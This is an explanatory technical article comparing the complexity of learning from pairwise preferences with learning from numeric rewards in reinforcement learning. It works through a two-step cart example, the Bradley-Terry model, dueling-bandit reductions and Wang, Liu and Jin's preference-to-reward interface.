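# The computational complexity of learning from pairwise preferences, compared with learning from numeric rewards

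## The learning problem and its three costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. In the standard version, the program receives a numeric reward after each step and learns to collect as much reward as possible. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge, usually a person, instead compares two outcomes and says only which is better.

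The best-known use of pairwise preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods that turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In the basic recipe, described by Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a scoring model to those choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Robotics uses comparisons too. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. In recommendation systems, users often find it easier to pick one of two items than to grade either.

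*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm built for rewards can run on comparisons at little extra cost, even though a comparison seems to be a poorer signal than a reward. A small task is the easiest place to see what counts as a cost.

### A cart with a battery

As an example, suppose a delivery cart works for two steps. At each step the cart is either charged or flat, and the learner picks either slow or fast. A slow step on a charged battery earns 0.6 and leaves the battery charged. A fast step on a charged battery earns 0.9, but half the time it drains the battery. A flat cart stands still and earns nothing, whatever the learner picks. The cart starts charged.

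This is a complete Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each pair of state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the cart got there. The number of steps is the horizon, written H, so H = 2 here. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states and actions in order. The cart has five trajectories that matter:

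| Trajectory | Rewards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| slow, then slow | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| slow, then fast | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.5 |
| fast, battery survives, then slow | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 |
| fast, battery survives, then fast | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 |
| fast, battery drains | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 |

A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that picks an action in each situation, and its value is the average total reward it earns. The policy "always fast" ends in the last two rows equally often, so its value is 1.35. The policy "slow, then fast" earns 1.5 every time, and no policy does better, because there is no reason to save the battery on the last step. Yet the best single trajectory, which earns 1.8, comes by chance from "always fast", the worse of the two policies. Judging trajectories is therefore not quite the same as judging policies, and the learner has to average over chance outcomes with either kind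 of feedback.

With numeric feedback, the learner sees the rewards in the middle column during the run. Rewards are fixed in this task, so one visit to a state and action reveals its reward, and the learner needs repeated runs only to estimate the chance of draining the battery. With comparisons, the learner sees none of these numbers. It runs the cart twice, shows both runs to the judge and receives one answer.

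Theorists model the judge as a comparison oracle, a procedure that takes two trajectories and returns a random answer. The probability of each answer depends on the trajectories' utilities, which are hidden numbers attached to them. For the cart, the utility is the total in the right-hand column. Wang and colleagues also require both trajectories to come from actual runs, since a person may have no sensible opinion about an artificial one, such as a screen of random pixels.

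The link function turns the difference in utility into a probability. It rises with the difference, and it gives one half when the two utilities are equal. The most common choice is the logistic curve, which yields the Bradley-Terry model, dating from 1952. With u(A) for the utility of A,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. In the cart example, "slow, then fast" totals 1.5 and the run in which the battery drained totals 0.9. The difference is 0.6, so the judge prefers the better run with probability 0.65 and picks the worse one roughly one time in three. Other link functions are possible, such as the straight line (x + 1)/2 when all totals lie between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry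 curve by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious.

### Questions, runs and computing time

Learning from comparisons uses three resources. Query complexity is the number of comparisons the judge must answer, sample complexity is the number of runs in the environment, and computational complexity is the algorithm's running time.

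An algorithm can keep one of the three costs low while another becomes very high. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that takes a reward-based algorithm and consults the judge about every run. It needs no more runs than the original, but the human workload grows with the number of runs, so a million runs require at least a million answers. Training also has to stop and wait for each one. Real systems avoid this by asking about only a small fraction of what they do. Christiano and colleagues trained a program to keep level with other cars in the Atari racing game Enduro using about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play.

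One could instead learn the whole reward function before starting reinforcement learning, but this shifts the difficulty to exploring the environment. Without a good initial dataset, the learner must first reach everything the reward function might have to rate, and Wang and colleagues point out that this exploration is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

Computing time can become enormous even when the learner needs only a modest amount of either kind of data. Suppose the learner keeps a list of every policy that the answers so far have not ruled out, and always runs the two whose comparison would be most informative. It wastes very few questions, but its list can be very long. For the cart, a policy without randomness makes three decisions (the first step, the second step if charged, the second step if flat), so the list starts with eight entries. For a task with 100 states,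 two actions and one fixed action per state, it starts with 2^100, about 10^30. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, report that several earlier algorithms with good guarantees on data eliminate policies in this way and cannot run efficiently even on tabular MDPs, the simple kind whose states and actions fit in a table.

Some results measure regret instead of counting runs. Regret is the total value lost, over all rounds, by not acting optimally from the start. In Wu and Sun's setting, the learner runs two policies in each round, and the losses from both count towards regret. If the best policy has value 1.5 and the learner tries "always slow" (value 1.2) against "always fast" (1.35), that round adds (1.5 − 1.2) + (1.5 − 1.35) = 0.45 to the regret. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks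 towards zero. Regret doesn't include the number of queries to the judge, so Wu and Sun count those separately, and their algorithm skips a query when its current estimates already agree about the pair.

Which cost matters most depends on prices, which have changed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari game at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 comparisons, at the US minimum wage, at about $36. Each comparison, of clips one or two seconds long, therefore cost less than a cent, and they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference about a language model's answers costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Using an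 AI judge in effect replaces queries to people with computing time. According to Lambert, human answers are noisy but not very biased, whereas a model's answers are consistent but have biases that pass into everything trained on them.

### Bounds and rates of growth

Complexity theory studies how much of a resource a problem requires, and its results are stated as bounds. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm needs at most a certain amount. A lower bound proves that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain amount on some instance of the problem. Showing that learning from preferences is harder than learning from rewards requires a lower bound for preferences that exceeds an upper bound for rewards. A large upper bound for preferences is not enough, because it may only reflect an inefficient algorithm or a loose proof.

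Most bounds describe how a cost grows and ignore constant factors. The notation Õ(f) means "at most proportional to f, up to logarithmic factors". *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs Õ(1/ε²) comparisons to find an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within ε of the best. For the cart, ε = 0.1 would rule out "always fast", whose value is 0.15 below the best. Halving ε multiplies the bound by four. The bound also grows with the horizon and with the number of features that describe the reward, but not with how complicated the environment's movements are, because the learner studies those movements without the judge.

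A cost is polynomial if it is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it multiplies by a constant factor each time n grows by one, as 2^n does. Generally, only polynomial algorithms remain usable as problems grow. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) show how much the formulation of a problem can matter. For a class of tasks that never end, the standard method of finding the best policy under comparisons takes time polynomial in the number of policies, which is itself exponential in the number of states. They rewrote the problem as a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints, solvable in polynomial time) that has 301 variables for a task with 100 states and two actions.

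An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of those problems. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular instances can still be easy.

### What a comparison leaves out

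A learner with exact rewards can simulate a comparison between two trajectories. It sums the rewards of each trajectory, applies the link function to the difference to get a probability, and samples the preference with that probability. Any algorithm that learns from preferences can therefore also run on exact rewards, so learning from preferences cannot require less data than learning from exact rewards.

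A learner that sees only comparisons lacks some of the information that numeric rewards provide. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. The cart's total takes four values in the table above, so reading it once can supply up to two bits, and a finer scale of rewards could supply more. Noise reduces the information from a comparison much further. Suppose the learner knows that two trajectories differ by 0.6 but has no idea which is better. An answer that follows the Bradley-Terry model is right 65% of the time, so it supplies about 0.06 bits.

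Comparisons also depend only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to the utility of every trajectory leaves the probabilities of the judge's answers unchanged, so the learner can recover utility at best up to an added constant. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the constant changes every policy's value equally. But the learner cannot tell from any number of comparisons whether the best available policy is good or only the least bad. Lambert notes this problem in language-model data, where the answer a person chose may be wrong, but less wrong than the alternative.

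All of this assumes that exact rewards are available, but people asked for scores don't provide them. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them. Even with a simulated judge that made no errors, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than fitting it to the true total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The information argument favors exact rewards, but it isn't enough to decide which kind of feedback to collect in practice. The open question is how much harder preferences make the problem, and whether learning from them takes more questions, more runs or more computing time.

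### Four places where the difficulty could lie

One candidate is the link function. The logistic curve flattens when the gap in utility is large, so nearly all answers favor the option with higher utility, whether the gap is large or enormous. Wu and Sun's guarantees accordingly get worse as the flattest part of the curve gets flatter.

Another difficulty comes from judging whole trajectories. A single judgment about a run of H steps does not show which step made the difference. Numeric feedback has the same defect when it arrives only at the end of a run, so comparison is not the sole cause. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats comparisons of runs as a weaker version of such end-of-run scores. RLHF for language models usually treats a complete response as a single action, which makes the horizon one and avoids much of the problem.

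The judge's answers may also fit no utility function, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. "Optimal policy" then needs a new definition before anyone can analyze the resources needed to find one.

The learner must also search for outcomes worth comparing. If it has never tried "slow, then fast", the judge has never seen it and cannot prefer it. Many theoretical algorithms search by optimism, acting as if the most favourable reward and environment still consistent with the data were the true ones. Finding that combination can be very hard computationally, so *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses random exploration instead.

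## Converting comparisons into rewards

The strongest argument that learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards uses a reduction, a way of solving one problem with an algorithm built for another. If a program can turn a judge's answers into numbers close to the hidden rewards, any algorithm that learns from rewards can also learn from comparisons, and the conversion is the only extra work.

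### Decisions with a single step

An early reduction of this kind covers tasks with a horizon of one. In a multi-armed bandit, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a numeric reward. In a dueling bandit, it picks two arms and sees only which one the judge prefers. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) assumes a linear link function, so that arm y beats arm x with probability (1 + u(y) − u(x))/2. If x stays fixed and the learner counts a win for y as 1 and a loss as 0, the average score of y is half its utility u(y) plus a constant that is the same for every y. An ordinary bandit algorithm that receives these scores as rewards will therefore find the best arm, and it needs only one comparison per round.

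Regret counts both arms, so a mediocre x adds regret in every round. Ailon and colleagues' algorithm Doubler divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. Within a period, it draws x at random from the arms that the bandit algorithm picked as y in the previous period, so x improves as y does. Over T rounds, this multiplies the regret by a factor of about log T if the bandit algorithm's regret grows like a power of log T, and by only a constant factor if it grows like a power of T. A second algorithm, MultiSBM, runs one copy of the bandit algorithm per arm and avoids the extra log T factor. The conversion also works in reverse, since a dueling-bandit algorithm can solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret. The two problems are therefore equally hard in this setting, up to constants and logarithms.

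Ailon and colleagues' third algorithm, Sparring, sets two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other and gives the winner a reward of 1. They could not prove a regret bound for it, but it had the lowest regret in all their simulations, which used six arms, up to 32,000 rounds and several link functions, including the logistic curve. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extended the reduction to judges whose answers need not come from utilities.

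A conversion can fail completely if the learner treats a pair of policies as a single action and takes a win for the first policy as its reward. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that such a learner ends up matching the best policy against the worst. In the cart example, it would settle on "slow, then fast" (value 1.5) against "always slow" (1.2) and lose 0.3 in every round from then on.

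### The preference-to-reward interface

Wang and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Their preference-to-reward interface is a program that sits between a reinforcement-learning algorithm and the judge. The algorithm explores the environment as usual and requests a reward for a whole trajectory, or for a single state and action if the judge can compare single steps. The interface returns a number and queries the judge only when necessary.

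It starts with a set of candidate reward functions, such as all weighted sums of some given features. It also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed baseline. When the algorithm requests a label for a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it computes, for every candidate still in the set, how much better τ is than τ₀. If the largest and smallest results differ by less than a tolerance 2ε₀, it returns the result of any one candidate, and the judge answers nothing.
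3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, it has the judge compare τ with τ₀ m times and records the fraction of answers that favour τ.
4. It inverts the link function: it finds the difference in utility, between −H and H, whose predicted probability comes closest to that fraction. This difference is the label.
5. It removes every candidate that fits the labels badly, meaning that its squared errors over all the judged trajectories add up to more than a threshold β.

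Suppose the baseline for the cart is "slow, then slow", with a total reward of 1.2, and the algorithm requests a label for "slow, then fast", with a total reward of 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers the second run 57.4% of the time. If it wins 574 of 1,000 comparisons, the label is ln(0.574/0.426) = 0.298, close to the true difference of 0.3. With 1,000 answers the label is typically off by about 0.06, and halving that error takes four times as many answers. The interface has to average the answers before inverting the logistic function, because the function is not linear. A single answer gives a fraction of 0 or 1, and inverting that would put the label at one end of the allowed range.

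Every label in this example is 1.2 lower than the true total, because the interface measures from the baseline. A constant shift like this doesn't affect the choice of policy.

The second step reduces the number of questions the judge must answer. Suppose each candidate consists of three numbers, one each for a slow step, a fast step and a step with a flat battery. The first label fixed the gap between fast and slow. The run "fast, battery survives, then slow" differs from the baseline by the same gap, so the interface can label it without the judge. "Fast, then fast" differs by twice the gap, which doubles the remaining uncertainty, so the interface may have to ask the judge. It must ask about the run in which the battery drained, because no earlier label gives any information about the third number. After that, a million more runs of the cart would need no further answers from the judge.

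### How often the candidates can disagree

The eluder dimension limits how often the interface must consult the judge. It is defined for a class of functions, using sequences of inputs built with a fixed tolerance. An input can join a sequence if two functions in the class differ on it by at least the tolerance, but the squares of their differences on the earlier inputs add up to no more than the square of the tolerance. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence that can be built with some fixed tolerance of at least ε. Each input in the sequence could still surprise a learner who knew, approximately, the function's values on the earlier ones.

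A table with 50 unrelated entries has an eluder dimension of about 50, since knowing 49 entries doesn't help predict the last. Linear functions of d features have a dimension of about d times a logarithm, which *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses to bound the number of rounds its algorithm needs. A linear reward with ten features therefore allows only a few dozen surprises, even if there are billions of possible trajectories. But *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the dimension is already exponential for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The dimension can overstate the difficulty, and a different algorithm does better on that same class. Still, bounds based on the eluder dimension guarantee little for reward models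 built from neural networks, the usual kind in RLHF.

The proof shows that the interface consults the judge on at most d trajectories, where d is the eluder dimension. The interface consults the judge only when two surviving candidates differ by at least 2ε₀ on the new trajectory, so at least one of them is wrong by ε₀ or more. Because that candidate survived, it must be close to the truth on all the trajectories already judged. The judged trajectories therefore form the kind of sequence that the eluder dimension measures, which limits their number to d. This argument requires accurate labels, because small errors in up to d labels add up. Each label must be accurate to about ε₀/√d, so the number of repeated comparisons, m, grows in proportion to d.

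Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so Wang and colleagues add an unknown constant to every candidate reward function, which makes the class slightly larger. For linear rewards, this adds one feature. For a general class, their bound on the dimension of the enlarged class is much looser, proportional to (H/ε)d^1.5, where d is the dimension of the original class.

### The theorem and a worked example

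The main result, Theorem 4 in the paper, combines the number of judged trajectories with the number of comparisons for each. With the interface, a reward-based algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy using

- C(ε, δ) runs in the environment, and
- Õ(d² / (α² g(ε)²)) comparisons,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ε | How far the final policy's value may fall below the best |
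| δ | The chance of failure allowed to the reward-based algorithm |
| C(ε, δ) | The number of runs that algorithm needs when it receives rewards |
| g(ε) | The largest error in the rewards that it can tolerate and still succeed |
| α | The smallest slope of the link function for utility differences between −H and H |
| d | The eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, including the added constant |

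Some papers use the slope factor κ, which is 1/α. The theorem sets ε₀ to g(ε)/2 so that the label errors stay within the algorithm's tolerance.

Suppose a task has 50 state-action pairs, a horizon of H = 5 and a target accuracy of ε = 0.5, and the judge compares single steps. Wang and colleagues combine the interface with UCBVI-BF, an algorithm for tabular tasks that favours actions it has tried less often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCBVI-BF needs about H³ × 50 / ε² = 125 × 50 / 0.25 = 25,000 runs. The tolerated error is about ε/H = 0.1 and d is about 50, so the bound on comparisons is 50² / (α² × 0.1²) = 250,000/α².

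So "no extra cost" refers only to runs in the environment, not to comparisons. The bound on comparisons is ten times the bound on runs even before the division by α². For the logistic curve, α is at most 1/4, so the bound on comparisons is at least 4 million. Doubling the number of state-action pairs would double the bound on runs and quadruple the bound on comparisons. The claim about runs also leaves out a constant factor. In the proof for tabular tasks, the algorithm is run with a target of ε/2 instead of ε so that it can tolerate errors in the rewards, which quadruples the number of runs if that number grows as 1/ε².

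Both figures are upper bounds on what a learner needs, and the one for comparisons is loose. In a table, the interface could find each entry's label once and store it. Accuracy of 0.1 takes about 1/(α² × 0.1²) = 100/α² answers per entry, or 5,000/α² for all 50. The remaining factor of 50 in the theorem comes from predicting the reward of one trajectory from the labels of others, which is unnecessary in a table.

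By the same arithmetic, 50 answers would be enough if the judge gave exact numeric rewards. Comparisons seem to need far more answers than that, but most people cannot give exact rewards. If the judge instead gave noisy scores between 0 and 1, the interface would have to average them in the same way, and the bound for the table would be about 5,000. The bound for comparisons is larger by a factor of 1/α².

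Collecting the m comparisons is also difficult in practice. In the example, the theorem calls for 5,000/α² independent comparisons of the same two items, but a person who answers the same question twice will probably just repeat the first answer. Independent answers would have to come from many judges who share the same utility. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings of K items, where one response counts as about K/2 independent comparisons under a common ranking model. They suspect that this saving is an artifact of the model.

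### Other ways to use the answers

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge about every sample. In the example, the algorithm makes 25,000 runs of five steps and requests 125,000 labels. Each label takes 100/α² comparisons, so the total would be 12.5 million/α², fifty times the theorem's bound, and training would pause for every label. The interface pauses training at most d times, about 50 here, and can send all the questions for one label together.

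If the learner learns the whole reward function first, the difficulty shifts to exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) bounds the number of runs needed to explore before any reward is known. Its algorithm sets a temporary reward for reaching each state, learns policies that get there, and then collects data with a mixture of those policies. It skips states that no policy reaches with appreciable probability, because they hardly affect any policy's value. The paper also proves a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε² runs for S states and A actions, which is S times the roughly SAH²/ε² runs needed when the reward is given. If the 50 pairs in the example were ten states with five actions each, the factor would be ten. The lower bound applies to a learner that must stop running the environment once the reward is known, so a learner that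 keeps exploring afterwards might need fewer runs.

Exploring first makes the human work easier to organise. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the learner builds a model of the environment without the judge and looks for pairs of policies whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It then runs each pair once and sends all the questions to people in a single batch. Ignoring factors of H, its bound for a tabular task is κ²d²/ε² comparisons, the same order as the interface's bound. The learner needs more runs, but it asks one question about each of many different pairs instead of thousands about the same pair, which suits human judges better.

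Wang and colleagues also rewrote one reward-based algorithm, the optimistic OMLE, to learn from comparisons directly. For rewards given to whole trajectories, this reduced the query bound's dependence on d from cubic to linear, compared with using the algorithm unchanged. But because the rewritten algorithm makes a query in every round, the number of queries also grows with the difficulty of learning the environment's dynamics. Which version needs fewer queries depends on whether the rewards or the dynamics are harder to learn. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* uses a different algorithm to support the general claim about trajectories, with the same sample complexity guarantee for comparisons as for scores given at the end of a trajectory.

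### What the theorem assumes

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems (2026)* cites the reduction as valid "under suitable conditions". Each of the four main conditions can fail.

The judge's answers must come from a utility in the set of candidates. Cyclic preferences do not come from any utility, and Wang and colleagues treat them separately, as a game between two players. If the true reward is not in the set, the surviving candidates may all give the same wrong value, and the interface will return it without consulting the judge or giving any warning.

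The link function must be known, and its slope must stay above some α greater than zero. Wang and colleagues prove that without these assumptions the best policy can be impossible to identify. Even a slightly wrong link biases the labels. If the judge in the cart example answers at random 10% of the time and the interface doesn't account for it, "Slow, then fast" wins 56.7% of comparisons instead of 57.4%. The label then converges to 0.27 instead of 0.30, and collecting more answers doesn't correct it. A very small α makes the query bound enormous, although *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) finds that the worst growth occurs only when the compared outcomes are far apart in utility.

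The reward-based algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards. This is easy to guarantee for tabular tasks, because if every step's reward is wrong by at most ε/(4H), the errors over H steps change a policy's value by at most ε/4. For algorithms without such a guarantee, Wang and colleagues replace each reward with a random choice between 2H and −2H whose average is the original reward, so a small error only slightly changes the probabilities of the two values. But the modified algorithm tolerates errors of only 1/C, where C is its number of runs. The theorem then gives d²C²/α² comparisons, or about 1.6 trillion/α² in the example, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of runs.

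Finally, the interface must find the two candidate reward functions that disagree most about a trajectory. For a table or a linear reward, this is a routine calculation, and Wang and colleagues state that their tabular algorithm is computationally efficient. Their general theorem covers the number of runs and comparisons, but not running time. When the reward model is a neural network, no known fast method is guaranteed to find the largest disagreement. Even fitting a single reward function can be difficult. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, the judge chooses among four answers instead of two. Every model that meets the paper's requirements has a non-convex likelihood, so a search for the best fit can stop at a local optimum.

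## What comparisons determine, and how many are needed

The reduction works only if the judge sometimes picks the worse outcome. The answers of a judge who never made a mistake would show only the order of the outcomes, and some decisions depend on the distances between them.

### A sure outcome or a gamble

Suppose a task offers two actions. The safe action always leads to an outcome worth x. The gamble leads to an outcome worth 1 half the time and one worth 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5. The learner should gamble if x is 0.4 and play safe if x is 0.6. A judge who makes no mistakes ranks the outcomes 0, x, 1 in both cases, so the learner can't work out which action is better from any number of comparisons between outcomes. With numeric feedback, it could do so after seeing each of the three rewards once.

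If each action always led to the same outcome, the learner could pick the action whose outcome ranks highest. When chance affects the outcome, a policy's value is an average over several outcomes, so the size of the differences in value between them also matters.

Wang and colleagues use the same task in their Lemma 3 to prove that a flat link function can make the best policy impossible to identify. Their three outcomes are worth either 0.5, 0 and −1 or 1, 0 and −0.5. If these values are rescaled so that the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the middle one is worth 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. If the judge never errs, the link function is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 where the utilities are equal and is flat everywhere else. The preference-to-reward interface cannot invert this function, because every positive difference in utility gives the same 100% win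 rate.

The judge's mistakes reveal how far apart the outcomes are in utility, provided the learner knows how the frequency of mistakes depends on that difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers the safe outcome to the worst one 59.9% of the time if x is 0.4, and 64.6% of the time if x is 0.6. With about 1,700 comparisons of those two outcomes, the learner can tell the cases apart with 98% reliability. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) make the general point in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that noise of a known form adds information to each answer.

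The distances are reliable only if the assumption behind them holds. A judge who notices every spelling mistake will almost always prefer the correctly spelled version of an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such consistency implies a large difference in utility, even if the judge hardly cares about spelling.

Comparing lotteries is another way to recover distances, and it works even if the judge never makes mistakes. If the learner can ask whether the judge prefers the safe outcome or the gamble, one answer settles that choice. By adjusting the gamble's odds after each answer, the learner can halve the range of possible values of x each time, so ten answers fix x to within 0.001. This method assumes that the judge values a gamble at its average utility. It is also unavailable in Wang and colleagues' model, which allows only comparisons of actual runs.

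Sometimes the structure of the task lets a comparison of two runs replace a comparison of lotteries. In the cart example, "slow, then fast" earns one slow step and one fast step. "Always fast" earns one fast step, followed by either a fast or a flat step with equal chance. The first policy is therefore better exactly when two slow steps are worth more than a fast step plus a flat one. Both pairs of steps appear in the table, as "slow, then slow" (1.2) and the run in which the battery drains (0.9). If the learner knows that a run's utility is the sum of its steps, it can identify the better policy from an unerring judge's comparison of these two runs.

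### An unknown or mistaken link function

Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues covers a judge who makes mistakes according to an unknown link function. The best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures, and so does a straight line that becomes less steep once the difference in utility exceeds 0.3. The logistic curve puts the middle outcome at 0.62 on the scale from worst to best, and the bent line puts it at 0.60. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome is therefore worse than the middle outcome under one link function and better under the other. (The published proof gives the odds of the gamble the wrong way round. With a 39% chance of the best outcome, the middle outcome is preferable under both.)

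The wrong choice in this example lowers expected utility by only about 1% of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Even without knowing the exact shape of the link function, the learner can also tell that the middle outcome beats an even gamble between the best and worst. Any link function that rises with the difference in utility implies that the 80% pair is further apart than the 70% pair, so the middle outcome must lie above the halfway point.

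In practice, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model and fit utilities to whatever answers they have. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar analyze what this fitting produces when the model is false. The model requires odds to multiply along a chain. If the odds are 7 to 3 for the first pair in Lemma 2 and 4 to 1 for the second, they must be 28 to 3 for the outer pair, the 90.3% above.

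Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if a developer independently draws the winning answers to a prompt from one source and the losing answers from another. An answer's utility is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is to come from the first source than from the second. The model may fail if someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one, because the two answers then depend on each other.

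When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness means the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So the learned utilities depend on which pairs the developer collected, no matter how many answers there are.

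For example, suppose the judge prefers the best outcome to the middle one 60% of the time, the middle one to the worst 60% of the time, and the best to the worst 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds for the first two pairs gives only 69% for the last, so no utilities fit all three. If the data contain hardly any comparisons of the best and middle outcomes, the fit matches the other two percentages and puts the middle outcome at 0.18, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. If they contain hardly any comparisons of the middle and worst outcomes, the fit puts it at 0.82. A learner choosing between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the best and worst would take the gamble in the first case and the middle outcome in the second, although the judge's preferences are the same in both.

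Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on 16 synthetic items. They trained one set of models on answers from a judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model. For another set, they altered the judge's probabilities to violate the Bradley-Terry model while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry utilities the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned utilities approached the same target for both judges. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry judge and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered judge.

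### Finding the best item and ranking them all

Queries are easiest to count when the judge never makes a mistake and has preferences without cycles. The learner can then find the best of n items in n − 1 comparisons by going through the list and keeping the better item each time. No method can use fewer, because every item except the best must lose at least once, and each comparison produces one loser. Scoring all the items takes n scores, so comparisons require no more queries than scores here.

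A full ranking takes more comparisons. There are n! possible orders of n items, and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 8,530 for 1,000 items. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs at most 8,977, which is close to this limit. Numeric feedback would take 1,000 scores, about 8.5 times fewer than the minimum number of comparisons, and this ratio grows with the logarithm of n.

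However, those scores must be very precise. Separating 1,000 items requires a scale with at least 1,000 levels, so each score carries about ten bits, while a comparison carries one. On a five-star scale, an average of 200 items would tie at each level. The saving therefore applies mainly when a machine measures the reward.

In *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994), Feige, Raghavan and colleagues study a judge who gives a wrong answer with some constant probability, independently each time. They prove that sorting n items with a chance Q of getting the order wrong takes on the order of n log(n/Q) comparisons, and that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate. For a fixed Q, the number of comparisons grows at the same rate as for a judge who never errs, although the constant factor is larger.

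Repeating every question is less efficient. Suppose the judge is wrong a third of the time and the learner runs merge sort on 1,000 items, taking a majority vote on each comparison. To get all of the roughly 9,000 majority votes right with 99% probability, the learner must ask each question about 190 times, for a total of 1.7 million answers. The number of repetitions grows logarithmically with n, which adds a second logarithmic factor to the bound. Feige and colleagues avoid this factor by inserting items with a binary search that can backtrack after a wrong answer.

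If the learner only needs to find the best item, the number of comparisons stays proportional to n for any fixed chance of failure. In a knockout tournament, half of the matches take place in the first round and a quarter in the second, so the learner can repeat each comparison a few more times in each successive round and still keep the total proportional to n. The extra repetitions make mistakes steadily rarer in later rounds.

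The Bradley-Terry model conflicts with the convenient assumption that the judge makes mistakes at a constant rate, because under the model the judge is close to guessing when two items are nearly equal. Suppose 1,000 items have utilities evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The judge prefers the better of two neighbours only 50.025% of the time, and ordering such a pair with 98% reliability takes about 16 million comparisons. Noisy scores have the same problem. If each score were typically off by 0.3, ordering the pair would still take about 1.4 million scores. Both numbers quadruple when the gap between the items halves.

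A learner that needs only a nearly optimal policy can leave neighbours this close unresolved, since confusing them causes a loss of only 0.001. If a complete ranking is needed and the answers contradict one another, the learner must also compute the ranking that fits them best, which can take far more effort than collecting the answers.

### Fewer questions for items with known features

Ranking 1,000 arbitrary items takes thousands of comparisons because every order is possible. If the learner knows some features of the items and the judge's preferences depend on those features in a simple way, most orders become impossible.

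Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item is a point in a d-dimensional space, with one dimension per feature. The judge has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. The learner knows the items' positions but not the ideal point. Linear utilities, which are weighted sums of the features, are a special case of this model.

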